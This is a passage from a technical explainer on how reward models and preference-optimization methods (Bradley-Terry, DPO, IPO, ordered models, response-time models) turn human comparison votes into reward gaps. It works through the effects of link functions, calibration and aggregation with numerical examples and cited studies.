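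They then scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers people strongly disagree about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed reward levels did so 13.4% of the time, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows reward distributions with more complicated shapes. On answers that several people had rated, the learned distributions had multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed strongly. But a distribution learned only from comparisons still can't recover average utility. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, an earlier evaluation found that models with normal reward distributions performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

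In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce the vote shares instead of recovering preference strength. They train several reward models and give each a weight. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward models that score A above B should have 60% of the total weight. Developers can then train a separate AI system on each reward model and pick one system at random to answer each question, or show users a range of answers.

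Halpern and colleagues prove that a small collection of reward models can match the shares closely, and that leaving out models that represent extreme views makes the match only slightly worse. Many different collections match the same shares, so the individual models needn't correspond to real groups of people. The approach also makes the opposite assumption to the pooled fit, treating every split as disagreement between people with firm preferences, even when each person is wavering.

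### Counting people equally

All these results assume that the goal is to maximize average utility. One could object that a minority shouldn't prevail over a majority just because it feels more strongly, and that one vote per person is fairer. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A rule that gives more weight to strong preferences also rewards exaggeration. If the minority could report a preference of 50 instead of 5, it would gain even more influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled training can avoid this problem if the trained system picks each answer with the probability given by the fitted link and faces the same mix of questions as in training. On average, everyone then fares as if the system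 had picked an annotator at random for each question and copied that person's choice. Annotators who know their own preferences have no reason to lie, because their vote matters only when the system copies it. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer loses this protection, since people can gain by misreporting under a Borda count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying a random person can lose almost all the achievable average utility when a small group cares intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. They didn't find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, where the losses were limited. A developer can also limit how much any person may lose, which would protect the low-income students but give up some average utility.

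The size of the minority's preference is uncertain because the figure of 5 units assumes that everyone has the same noise scale. If the minority's choices are instead five times less noisy, its members prefer B by no more than the majority prefers A, and A is better on average by 0.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated strength from each person's choices with a logistic link, so we can't use their four datasets to tell stronger preferences from less noisy choices.

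Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such rules as a social and policy question as well as a technical one. A pooled fit doesn't follow either rule exactly. If each person cast one vote for the option they usually pick, A would win 70% to 30%, while average utility favours B by 0.8 if the noise scales are equal. The pooled fit gives A 51.4% because the majority prefer A only mildly and often pick B. A developer who wanted to count people equally would have to ask each person several times and record the answer they gave most often.

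## How the link shapes a reward model and the policy trained on it

Developers use reward gaps to train an AI system, so an error in the link can affect the system's answers. Researchers call the system a *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Some link errors cancel out during training, while others make the policy favour the worse answer.

### From reward gaps to odds

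A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which is a charge for moving the policy away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) For a policy π that started as π_ref, they maximize

average reward − β × [sum over answers y of π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

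The sum is zero if the policy hasn't moved, and β sets the price of moving.

With only two answers, the best policy is easy to derive. Suppose A has probability q before training and p afterwards. The derivative of the objective with respect to p is

(r_A − r_B) − β [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))],

which is zero when

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally that the new probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). They also show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the best policy unchanged, so it doesn't matter that comparisons don't determine the zero point of utility.

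In the opening example, 75% of people preferred A, which gave a logistic gap of 1.10. Suppose the policy starts at 50% for each answer and β is 1. Raising A to 75% adds 0.27 to the average reward and incurs a KL penalty of 0.13, for a net gain of 0.14. Raising it to 90% would add 0.44 but incur a penalty of 0.37, for a net gain of only 0.07. The optimum is exactly 75%, which matches the voters' share. In general, training multiplies the policy's starting odds by the voters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the voters' odds of three to one become 3^10, or 59,049 to one, and the policy almost never produces B.

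DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts this formula to express the reward gap between two answers as β times the change in their log-odds since training began. It therefore has the same optimum and depends on the link as much as a reward model does.

### Stretches and bends

Most of the difference between the logistic and probit links is a uniform rescaling of reward gaps. If a reward model doubles every gap, a developer who also doubles β gets exactly the same policy, because the policy depends only on the ratio of gap to β. Someone who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best will make this correction without knowing about the error.

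A bend in the scale, by contrast, enlarges some gaps more than others. Suppose the noise is normal but the developer uses the logistic link. If the gap for a 75% majority is one unit, the true gap for a 99% majority is 3.45 units, but the logistic link gives 4.18. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of A over B in each case. Here β is measured on the logistic scale, and the probit gaps are rescaled to match the logistic gaps at 75%.

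| Majority for A | β = 1, true gap | β = 1, logistic gap | β = 0.5, true gap | β = 0.5, logistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 9 | 65 | 81 |
| 99% | 44 | 99 | 1,955 | 9,801 |
| 99.9% | 153 | 999 | 23,500 | 998,000 |

The error in the logistic gap matters more when the penalty is weaker. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy originally writes B a thousand times as often as A. With the true gap for a 99% majority, training would raise A to 66% of the two answers' combined share. With the logistic gap, it would raise A to 91%. No single β gives the right multiplier for every majority. When β is 1, increasing it by 21% would lower the multiplier for a 99% majority from 99 to the correct 44, but it would also lower the multiplier for a 75% majority from the correct 3 to 2.5.

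In this example the better answer gains too much, which is a fairly mild failure. The policy moves further from its starting point than the developer intended, perhaps towards answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. A bend does more harm when the policy can't adjust each answer separately. A language model always has this constraint, since a change in its general habits affects its answers to many questions at once.

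The choice of link can change which policy training produces, as in this example adapted from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). People choose Y over X 90% of the time, Z over X two thirds of the time, and Y over Z 81.8% of the time. Logistic rewards of 0 for X, 2.20 for Y and 0.69 for Z fit all three figures. Suppose the policy can produce Y only if it produces X twice as often as Y. This mixture has an average reward of 0.73, so training favors it over always giving Z. A developer who fitted the probit link to the first two figures would get 0.427 for the mixture and 0.431 for Z, and would train the policy to give Z.

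The probit fit predicts that Y beats Z 80.3% of the time instead of 81.8%. By the earlier standard for comparing links, an experimenter would need nearly 5,000 votes on that pair to detect the difference, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly. Two links this hard to tell apart can lead to opposite policies, but only when the policies are nearly equal in average reward.

Munos and colleagues instead used the example to show that the policy with the highest average reward isn't always the one people choose most often, even when the logistic link is exactly right. Here, Z beats the mixture in 50.5% of comparisons.

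Assuming the wrong link can also noticeably worsen training results. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports tests in which most methods that assumed a logistic link did significantly worse when the true link was linear.

### When order is enough

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n answers to a question and developers keep the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Cubing every reward, for example, would leave the choice unchanged. It could change the result of training with a KL penalty, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because rewards of 1 and 2 would become 1 and 8.

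Sun and colleagues call a reward model *order-consistent* if it ranks any two answers the same way as the true reward. They argue that order consistency is enough for a developer who only wants to find the best answer, so the Bradley-Terry model is one choice among many. As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison from that answer alone.

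They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, each time picking the best of 500 answers. An existing reward model simulated the annotators, with errors that followed the logistic link. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, which did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since the Bradley-Terry models had the correct link, knowing the link seems to help little for picking the best answer. Sun and colleagues didn't test training with a KL penalty, because fine-tuning a separate policy for each run would have taken too much computation.

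They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotators will be order-consistent with high probability. But the proof requires the model to match more than 85% of the annotators' choices, and no model can do that if people typically split 75 to 25.

### Which pairs people compared

A bend in the link can even reverse the order of two answers when people compare only some pairs. Suppose the noise is normal, and people choose answer A over a poor answer C 99% of the time. Nobody compares answer B with C directly, but people choose B over a middling answer M 88.5% of the time, and M over C equally often.

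Under the correct probit link, A is 2.33 above C, and B is 1.20 + 1.20 = 2.40 above C. B is slightly better and would win 52.9% of direct comparisons with A. Under the logistic link, A is 4.60 above C, but B is only 2.04 + 2.04 = 4.08 above C. The reward model therefore ranks A first and predicts that B would win 37% of comparisons with A. Best-of-n sampling would pick A over B, and more votes on the same three pairs wouldn't correct the ranking.

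Munos and colleagues prove a general result about this dependence, assuming that each pair consists of two independent draws from the same policy and that the number of votes is unlimited. Under these assumptions, the logistic fit makes each answer's predicted win rate against that policy's answers equal to its actual win rate, much as it matched total wins in the earlier three-answer example.

Now suppose the fitted rewards mispredict how often D beats E, and E becomes more common in the data. D's overall win rate moves towards the rate at which it actually beats E, but the old rewards predict a move towards a different rate. The best-fitting rewards must therefore change to match D's new win rate. So if no set of rewards fits all the frequencies, the reward model depends on which answers people happened to compare.

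This causes trouble when developers alternate between training the policy and collecting new comparisons. The new policy writes different answers, so the best-fitting rewards can change even if people's preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues instead recommend a model that takes both answers as input and predicts how often one beats the other. Ideally, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears, but with limited data it will be less accurate for rare pairs.

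The same result also shows when a logistic fit ranks answers correctly. If all pairs share one increasing link, a better answer has a higher win rate against any fixed mix of answers. A logistic fit that matches these win rates must give the better answer a higher reward, even if the gaps between rewards are wrong. This requires the answers in each pair to be drawn independently and the reward model to be flexible enough to score each answer separately. The example with M violates independence, as does pairing only the best and worst answers, which Qwen2's developers did.

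According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), fitting a logistic model to pairs from any source gives the rewards whose predicted vote shares are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often, so a developer who collects many votes on easy pairs will get a model that fits those pairs well but fits the rest worse.

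To check this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting rewards. Logistic rewards could reproduce the first set exactly but not the second. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted vote shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second. The learned rewards approached the best-fitting ones equally well in both cases. More data brings a reward model closer to the best logistic approximation of the preferences, which may still differ from the preferences themselves.

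A perfect fit can also mislead, because the Bradley-Terry model can hold when nobody has expressed a preference. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a question come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer uses one program to write good answers and another to write bad ones, and labels every good answer the winner. If the good program writes a certain answer three times as often as the bad one does, that answer gets a reward of ln 3, or 1.10. The reward gaps between answers then measure how the two programs differ.

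They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the correct order for the test pairs. The model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 74.0% of the pairs correctly, and the one trained on SHP ranked 78.4%, although its reward gaps were smaller on average. Nearly half of SHP's labels are noisy, by the estimate mentioned earlier, but its comparisons covered the kinds of differences found in the test pairs much better. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82.2%.

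*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can rank answers in the wrong order even with unlimited votes and exactly logistic noise. In its example, three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the policy initially gives each a third of the time. Training can adjust only one number, θ. Raising θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best answer less likely, relative to the worst.

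Suppose nearly all the votes compare the middle answer with the worst. The middle answer wins 73.1% of them, and DPO raises θ until the policy implies the same win rate. If β is 10, the policy then gives the middle answer 36.7% of the time, the worst 33.2% and the best 30.1%. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. If people had compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would have lowered θ and made the best answer more likely.

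Training in two stages avoids this failure if the reward model is accurate, because the policy can always stay where it started, so its average reward never has to fall. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a version of DPO with extra variables that account for what the policy can't represent. In their tests on language models, this version agreed with held-out human preferences more often than ordinary DPO did.

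### Unanimous labels

If all 100 annotators prefer A, the logistic gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β. The best policy then always gives A instead of B, no matter how high the penalty is or how rarely the policy gave A before training.

Small samples often look unanimous when the underlying preference isn't. AI training usually collects only one vote per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Larger samples can also mislead. If each person picks B with a probability of one in a thousand, the true logistic gap is 6.9, but 100 votes will contain no vote for B about 90% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns against inferring certainty from such data.

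In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and votes on similar answers push it in opposite directions. A separate reward model also helps keep the gaps moderate. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this is one reason why Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues considered DPO risky in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Without the reward model, the policy can end up always giving the same answer.

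Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), doesn't convert votes into utilities at all. It maximizes the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. A win probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous votes have a limited effect. If there are only two answers and the comparison policy gives each half the time, the log-odds of A over B rise by

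(P(A over B) − ½) / τ.

IPO uses the linear link from the table of implied gaps. If β and τ are set so that a 75% majority triples the odds under both methods, a 99% majority multiplies them by 99 under DPO and by 8.6 under IPO. A unanimous vote multiplies them by 9 under IPO and increases them without limit under DPO. If the noise is logistic, IPO greatly understates strong preferences. This is not an error by IPO's own standard, because it is designed to win comparisons rather than to measure utility. With more than two answers, IPO scores each by its average win rate, which depends on the comparison policy in the same way as a Borda count depends on the alternatives.

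In practice, IPO trains on single votes. For each one, it pushes the change in log-odds towards 1/(2τ) in favour of the winner. If A wins 75 votes out of 100, the targets average 0.25/τ, which matches the formula. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that giving every pair the same target exaggerates weak preferences and weakens strong ones. The objection is fair when each pair has one vote and the policy is flexible enough to meet every target exactly. It is weaker when many votes on similar pairs disagree, because the policy then fits their average.

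The fixed target can also be too small. If τ is 0.1, a vote for A can multiply the odds of A over B by at most e^5, or about 148. A policy that started out a thousand times more likely to write B than A would still write B nearly seven times as often after training that met the target exactly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the starting policy favours the losing answer by more than the target can offset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers could become much rarer while a third answer that nobody compared with them takes their place.

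### Inferred preferences near 0 and 1

Strong preferences also make it risky to infer how people would choose between two answers they never compared. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time in the data, and C beats B 98% of the time. By the composition rule, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 66.9% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli imagine two reward models trained on this data that both learn the 98% figure exactly. One learns that A beats B 99.99% of the time and the other learns 98.01%, each about one percentage point from the correct figure.

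The first model predicts that A beats C 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50.1%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first model, but their formula gives 0.995, which strengthens their point.) If β is 1 and the policy starts with even odds of giving A or C, training on the first model makes it give A about 200 times as often as C, while training on the second leaves the odds almost even.

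The swing is so large because a percentage point corresponds to a much larger change in the reward gap near 100% than near 50%. The reward gap between A and B is 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second. Near the figures in the dataset, a small change in the frequency of A over B moves the inferred frequency of A over C about 22 times as far. If the two known frequencies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the inferred frequency would move more than twice as far as the frequency of A over B in 7.4% of cases, and more than ten times as far in 0.3%. These shares could be lower or higher in real datasets, depending on how many lopsided pairs they contain.

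Switching to another smooth link doesn't remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric link that approaches 0 and 100% without reaching them. The probit link reduces the sensitivity slightly in this example, giving predictions of 95.2% and 50.1%.

Training does little to prevent such errors. On votes between A and B, the first model's average logistic loss is only 0.036 higher than that of a model that learns exactly 99%, and the second model's is only 0.003 higher. A developer who needs to know how A compares with C would do better to ask people directly, since 20 votes would usually be enough to distinguish 50% from 99.5%.

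## Whether reward gaps match independently measured strength

Developers can check a predicted vote share by collecting more votes. To check the reward gap behind it, they need some other measure of how much people prefer one answer to another, such as a price, a grade like "slightly better", or the time people take to choose.

### Two kinds of calibration

A reward model has *probability calibration* if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, answers that it gives a 75% chance of winning should win 75% of the time. It has *strength calibration* if its reward gaps are proportional to how much more people value one answer than another, measured without using choice frequencies.

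A reward model can predict votes accurately even if its reward gaps don't match the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 75% of people prefer one cake recipe to another, and 75% prefer one explanation of a medical test to another. The typical person would pay 10 cents extra for the better recipe and $5 extra for the better explanation, but the votes are equally lopsided because the explanations are much harder to compare. A logistic reward model that gives both pairs a gap of 1.10 predicts both votes correctly, even though the preference between explanations is 50 times as strong, measured by what people would pay.

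A model can also get the ratios between its gaps right while getting the choice probabilities wrong. If we double every gap in a perfect model, it predicts a 90 to 10 split where people split 75 to 25, but the ratios between its gaps stay correct.

Probability calibration also does not show which link measures strength correctly. If each pair can have its own gap, the logistic and probit links both reproduce majorities of 75% and 99% exactly. But the second preference is 4.18 times as strong as the first under the logistic link and 3.45 times as strong under the probit link.

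### Predicted probabilities against labels

The usual measure of probability calibration is the *expected calibration error*. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes it by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the difference between predicted and actual win rates, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model predicts 70% for 60 pairs and gets 39 of them right (65%), and predicts 90% for 40 pairs and gets 32 right (80%). The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

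This average can hide large errors. If people split 90 to 10 on easy questions and 60 to 40 on hard ones, and both kinds are equally common, a model that always predicts 75% has a calibration error of zero even though it is off by 15 points on every question.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that ordinary reward models produce uncalibrated scores, which show only which answer is better. Its alternative gives each answer a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings and ties those ratings to absolute quality with labels of good, normal or bad. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% on part of the benchmark RM-Bench, after fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to half the data and testing it on the other half. This figure applies to the recalibrated model, not to its raw scores.

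RM-Bench and RewardBench, another common benchmark, record one correct winner per pair, so they can test whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy but not whether it predicts how people's votes would split. If people split 60 to 40 and the benchmark lists the majority's choice as correct, a prediction of 100% for that choice scores better than the accurate 60%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on RewardBench 2 that better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because a small slip in these tasks makes the whole answer wrong.

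Datasets with several votes per pair allow a more direct check. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

| Reward model | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every vote | 67% | 58% |
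| Skywork, a larger public model | 84% | 76% |

The models were too cautious when annotators agreed and too confident when annotators saw a tie. Part of the excess confidence comes from the measure, because the favoured answer's probability can't fall below 50%. No symmetric link could remove the error on ties, since every symmetric link gives the answer with the higher reward more than a 50% chance.

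*CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from Chatbot Arena ratings, and found that the reward model overvalued the answers of particular chatbots. A wrong link function would distort all gaps of the same size equally, so it can't explain this bias.

### Graded answers

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are the most common direct evidence of preference strength in AI training data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected these grades for 7,118 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators per pair rated each response from 1 to 5, then compared the two on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better".

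Annotators often disagreed about the grade, with agreement of 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs with widely spread grades or an average near zero. The final grades are consistent partly because this filtering removed the difficult cases.

The average grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the separate ratings of the two answers. This suggests that people can report preference strength consistently, though the same annotators gave the grades and the ratings in the same task and may have tried to make them match.

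Reward models match such judgments much less closely. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared reward models for robots with detailed human ratings of 1,000 test cases. Its best small model had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings when it judged pairs and 0.42 when it scored single cases. Rank correlation depends only on order, so converting the same scores with a different link would not improve it.

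### Margins, weights and soft labels

According to Lambert, developers usually discard the grades and train only on which answer won. Llama 2's developers instead subtracted a *margin* m, which was larger for stronger grades:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The loss for a reward gap of 1.10 in the right direction is 0.29 without a margin, 0.64 with a margin of 1 and 2.04 with a margin of 3, so the model has to widen the gap to reduce the loss.

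Suppose 75 of 100 annotators call A slightly better, the other 25 call B slightly better, and the margin for "slightly better" is 1. The margin raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10, a logistic prediction of 75%, to 1.78, a prediction of 86%. If the annotators split the same way but all say "much better", with a margin of 3, the gap is 3.70. Margins can make gaps reflect the grades, but they also make the predicted probabilities less well calibrated, and the sizes of the gaps depend largely on the margins the developer picked.

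Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade, so that a "much better" counts as three votes. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer A and all 100 use the same grade, the best gap stays at 1.10. If the 75 call A much better and the other 25 call B slightly better, the weighted votes are 225 to 25, and the best gap is 2.20.

They compared the methods on the same pairs, using the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

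| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model that predicts helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by grade | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting by grade helped slightly, while margins made little or no difference. Llama 3's developers later dropped the margin because its gains were diminishing. But RewardBench records only which answer scores higher, so these results don't show whether any method made the gaps more accurate.

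A *soft label* turns each grade into a target probability. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Training then pushes the reward gap toward 1.10. This works if the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the labels average 80% when 60% of annotators answer "better" (100%) and 40% answer "same" (50%).

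People may not use the words this way. If two answers differ only by a typo, everyone may prefer the correct one but call it only slightly better. A soft label of 75% then understates how often people would choose it, although the small reward gap may describe the strength of their preference well.

The next table shows settings that *Beyond Binary Preferences* lists from earlier work. It also shows the gaps that the soft labels imply, scaled so that "slightly better" is one unit.

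| Grade | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Logistic gap | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 65% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Switching links changes the reward gap for the top grade by about 10%. Changing that grade's soft label from 95% to 99% would change the gap more, and the grade's wording gives no reason to prefer either number.

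*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) relies on judgments of which of two preferences is stronger, so it doesn't have to assign numbers to grades. It then uses the reward gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one.

### Ordered models still need a link

*Beyond Binary Preferences* learns from data how large a gap each grade represents. It divides the utility scale at *cut-points* ζ and assumes that annotators form a noisy impression of the gap, then report the grade for the interval it falls in:

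P(grade k or lower) = F(ζ_k − gap).

The paper uses a logistic F, which makes this the *ordered logit*; with a normal F it would be the *ordered probit*. Rao and Kupper's model of ties has the same form, with one cut-point on each side of zero.

Suppose there are five grades, with cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a gap of 1.10, the ordered logit predicts that 29% of annotators will call A much better, 36% slightly better, 19% about equal, 12% slightly worse and 4% much worse.

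Grades are especially useful when preferences are nearly unanimous. In this example, if the gap grows from 4 to 5, A's share of the votes rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, but the share of annotators who call A much better rises from 88% to 95%. By the standard used earlier to compare links, telling the two gaps apart takes about 1,500 votes on each pair, or about 230 grades on each.

The size of the estimated gap still depends on the link. Suppose 12% of annotators call the first of two equally good answers "much better", and 95% do so for another pair. Measured in units of the highest cut-point, the second pair's gap is 2.5 under the ordered logit, 2.4 under the ordered probit and 3.5 with Cauchy noise. With a single pair, any link can fit any set of percentages if the cut-points are adjusted. Data on many pairs can test the link, but only if annotators use the same cut-points throughout.

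*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested its model on 448 pairs from HelpSteer2. The model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. The paper also froze the rewards of models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, and then fitted cut-points to them. The best of these predicted the exact grade for 16.1% of pairs and came within one grade for 48.7%.

These figures are low. In the data that Wang and colleagues describe, 22% of the average grades were zero and another 33% were one grade away from zero, so on a test set with the same mix, always answering "no preference" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. The ordered model beats this rule, but the frozen models don't.

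The ordered model did less well at picking the better answer, with the highest average RewardBench score in three of six combinations of language model and dataset. The paper reports that when the model ranked two answers wrongly, the average reward gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. Because each model has its own unit of reward, some of this reduction may be a change of scale.

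### Response time

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how to use response times to infer preferences without assuming a particular noise distribution.

In the working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first give an example in which people with varying attitudes to risk choose between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Sixty percent take the certain dollar, but the gamble has the higher average utility because those who like it have stronger preferences. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the dollar has the higher average utility. Without any restriction on the noise, an analyst cannot infer from choices alone which option has the higher average utility.

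Their theorem adds the assumption that a larger momentary utility gap always produces a faster choice. If at every moment A has been chosen at least as many times as B, A's average utility must be at least as high as B's. Suppose that of 100 people, 25 have chosen A and 5 have chosen B after two seconds, and A finishes ahead 51 to 49. If A also leads at every other moment, its average utility is at least as high as B's. If B had led 25 to 5 after two seconds and the final count were the same, the theorem would not settle which option has the higher average utility, because the minority who chose B might have strong enough preferences to outweigh the majority.

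If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank preferences by strength. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 choices. The momentary gap is then below zero 25 times and, by symmetry, more than twice its average about 25 times. Those last 25 must be the fastest choices of A, because response time falls as the gap grows. The 25th-fastest time therefore corresponds to twice the average gap, and a shorter time for another pair, calculated in the same way, indicates a stronger preference. This method can't show how much stronger, because the curve relating time to gap can have any falling shape.

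The *drift-diffusion model* specifies that curve. It describes a choice as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate v equal to the utility gap. The person chooses A when the total reaches b, or B when it reaches −b. This gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

which is the logistic link with a noise scale of 1/(2b). The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv). If we count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/b, which is proportional to the utility gap. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this property to adapt reward models to new users.

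If b is 1, a 75% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.55 and an average time of 0.91. A 99% majority corresponds to 2.30 and 0.43, and a 99.99% majority to 4.61 and 0.22. The 99% and 99.99% majorities are hard to distinguish by voting, but the average time halves between them. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that for linear reward models, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth.

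Response times can also help when people disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that if everyone has the same threshold b, response times and anonymous choices are together enough to recover average utility. In the earlier example with a strong minority, the minority's quick choices would count for more.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a logistic fit without response times. The improvement is small, and the target was an average of logistic fits to each person's choices, so the result doesn't show whether the logistic link is right. A cautious person with a high b would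 also take longer to choose at the same utility gap, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preference.

### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero in last place. The reward model learns gaps that make this ranking probable under Luce's rule, applied repeatedly to pick first place, then second, and so on.

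Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 2, 5 and 9 seconds. If the model assigns them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18.

It is only 0.03 when the same gaps are in the opposite order. The method reduces to Bradley-Terry when a group has a single comparison. The method doesn't assume how many seconds correspond to a given gap, but Luce's rule still implies a particular noise distribution for the ranking.

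Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring strength calibration by the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of utility gaps. Doubling every reward would change the calibration error but not this correlation. Computing the correlation exactly requires the true utilities, which are known only in simulations.

In simulations, ResponseRank recovered preference strength better than Bradley-Terry and needed 61% to 83% of the data to match Bradley-Terry's performance. Shuffling the response times removed much of the advantage, so the times carried useful information.

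The results on real data were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to grade and explain their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. Annotators' stated grades raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

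The last result shows that reward models benefit from knowing the vote shares. But agreement between annotators is a choice frequency, so the result isn't independent evidence that reward gaps match preference strength. On MultiPref's own test pairs, even random rankings beat the main Bradley-Terry model, probably because they reduced overfitting.

### How much of the error comes from the link

The choice of link function probably explains little of the miscalibration in the predicted probabilities. In the earlier examples that combined two equal majorities, the logistic and probit predictions differed by at most about one percentage point, and the Cauchy prediction differed from the logistic by about five. Those differences are small compared with Skywork's overconfidence on MultiPref, where it gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 76% when most annotators saw a tie.

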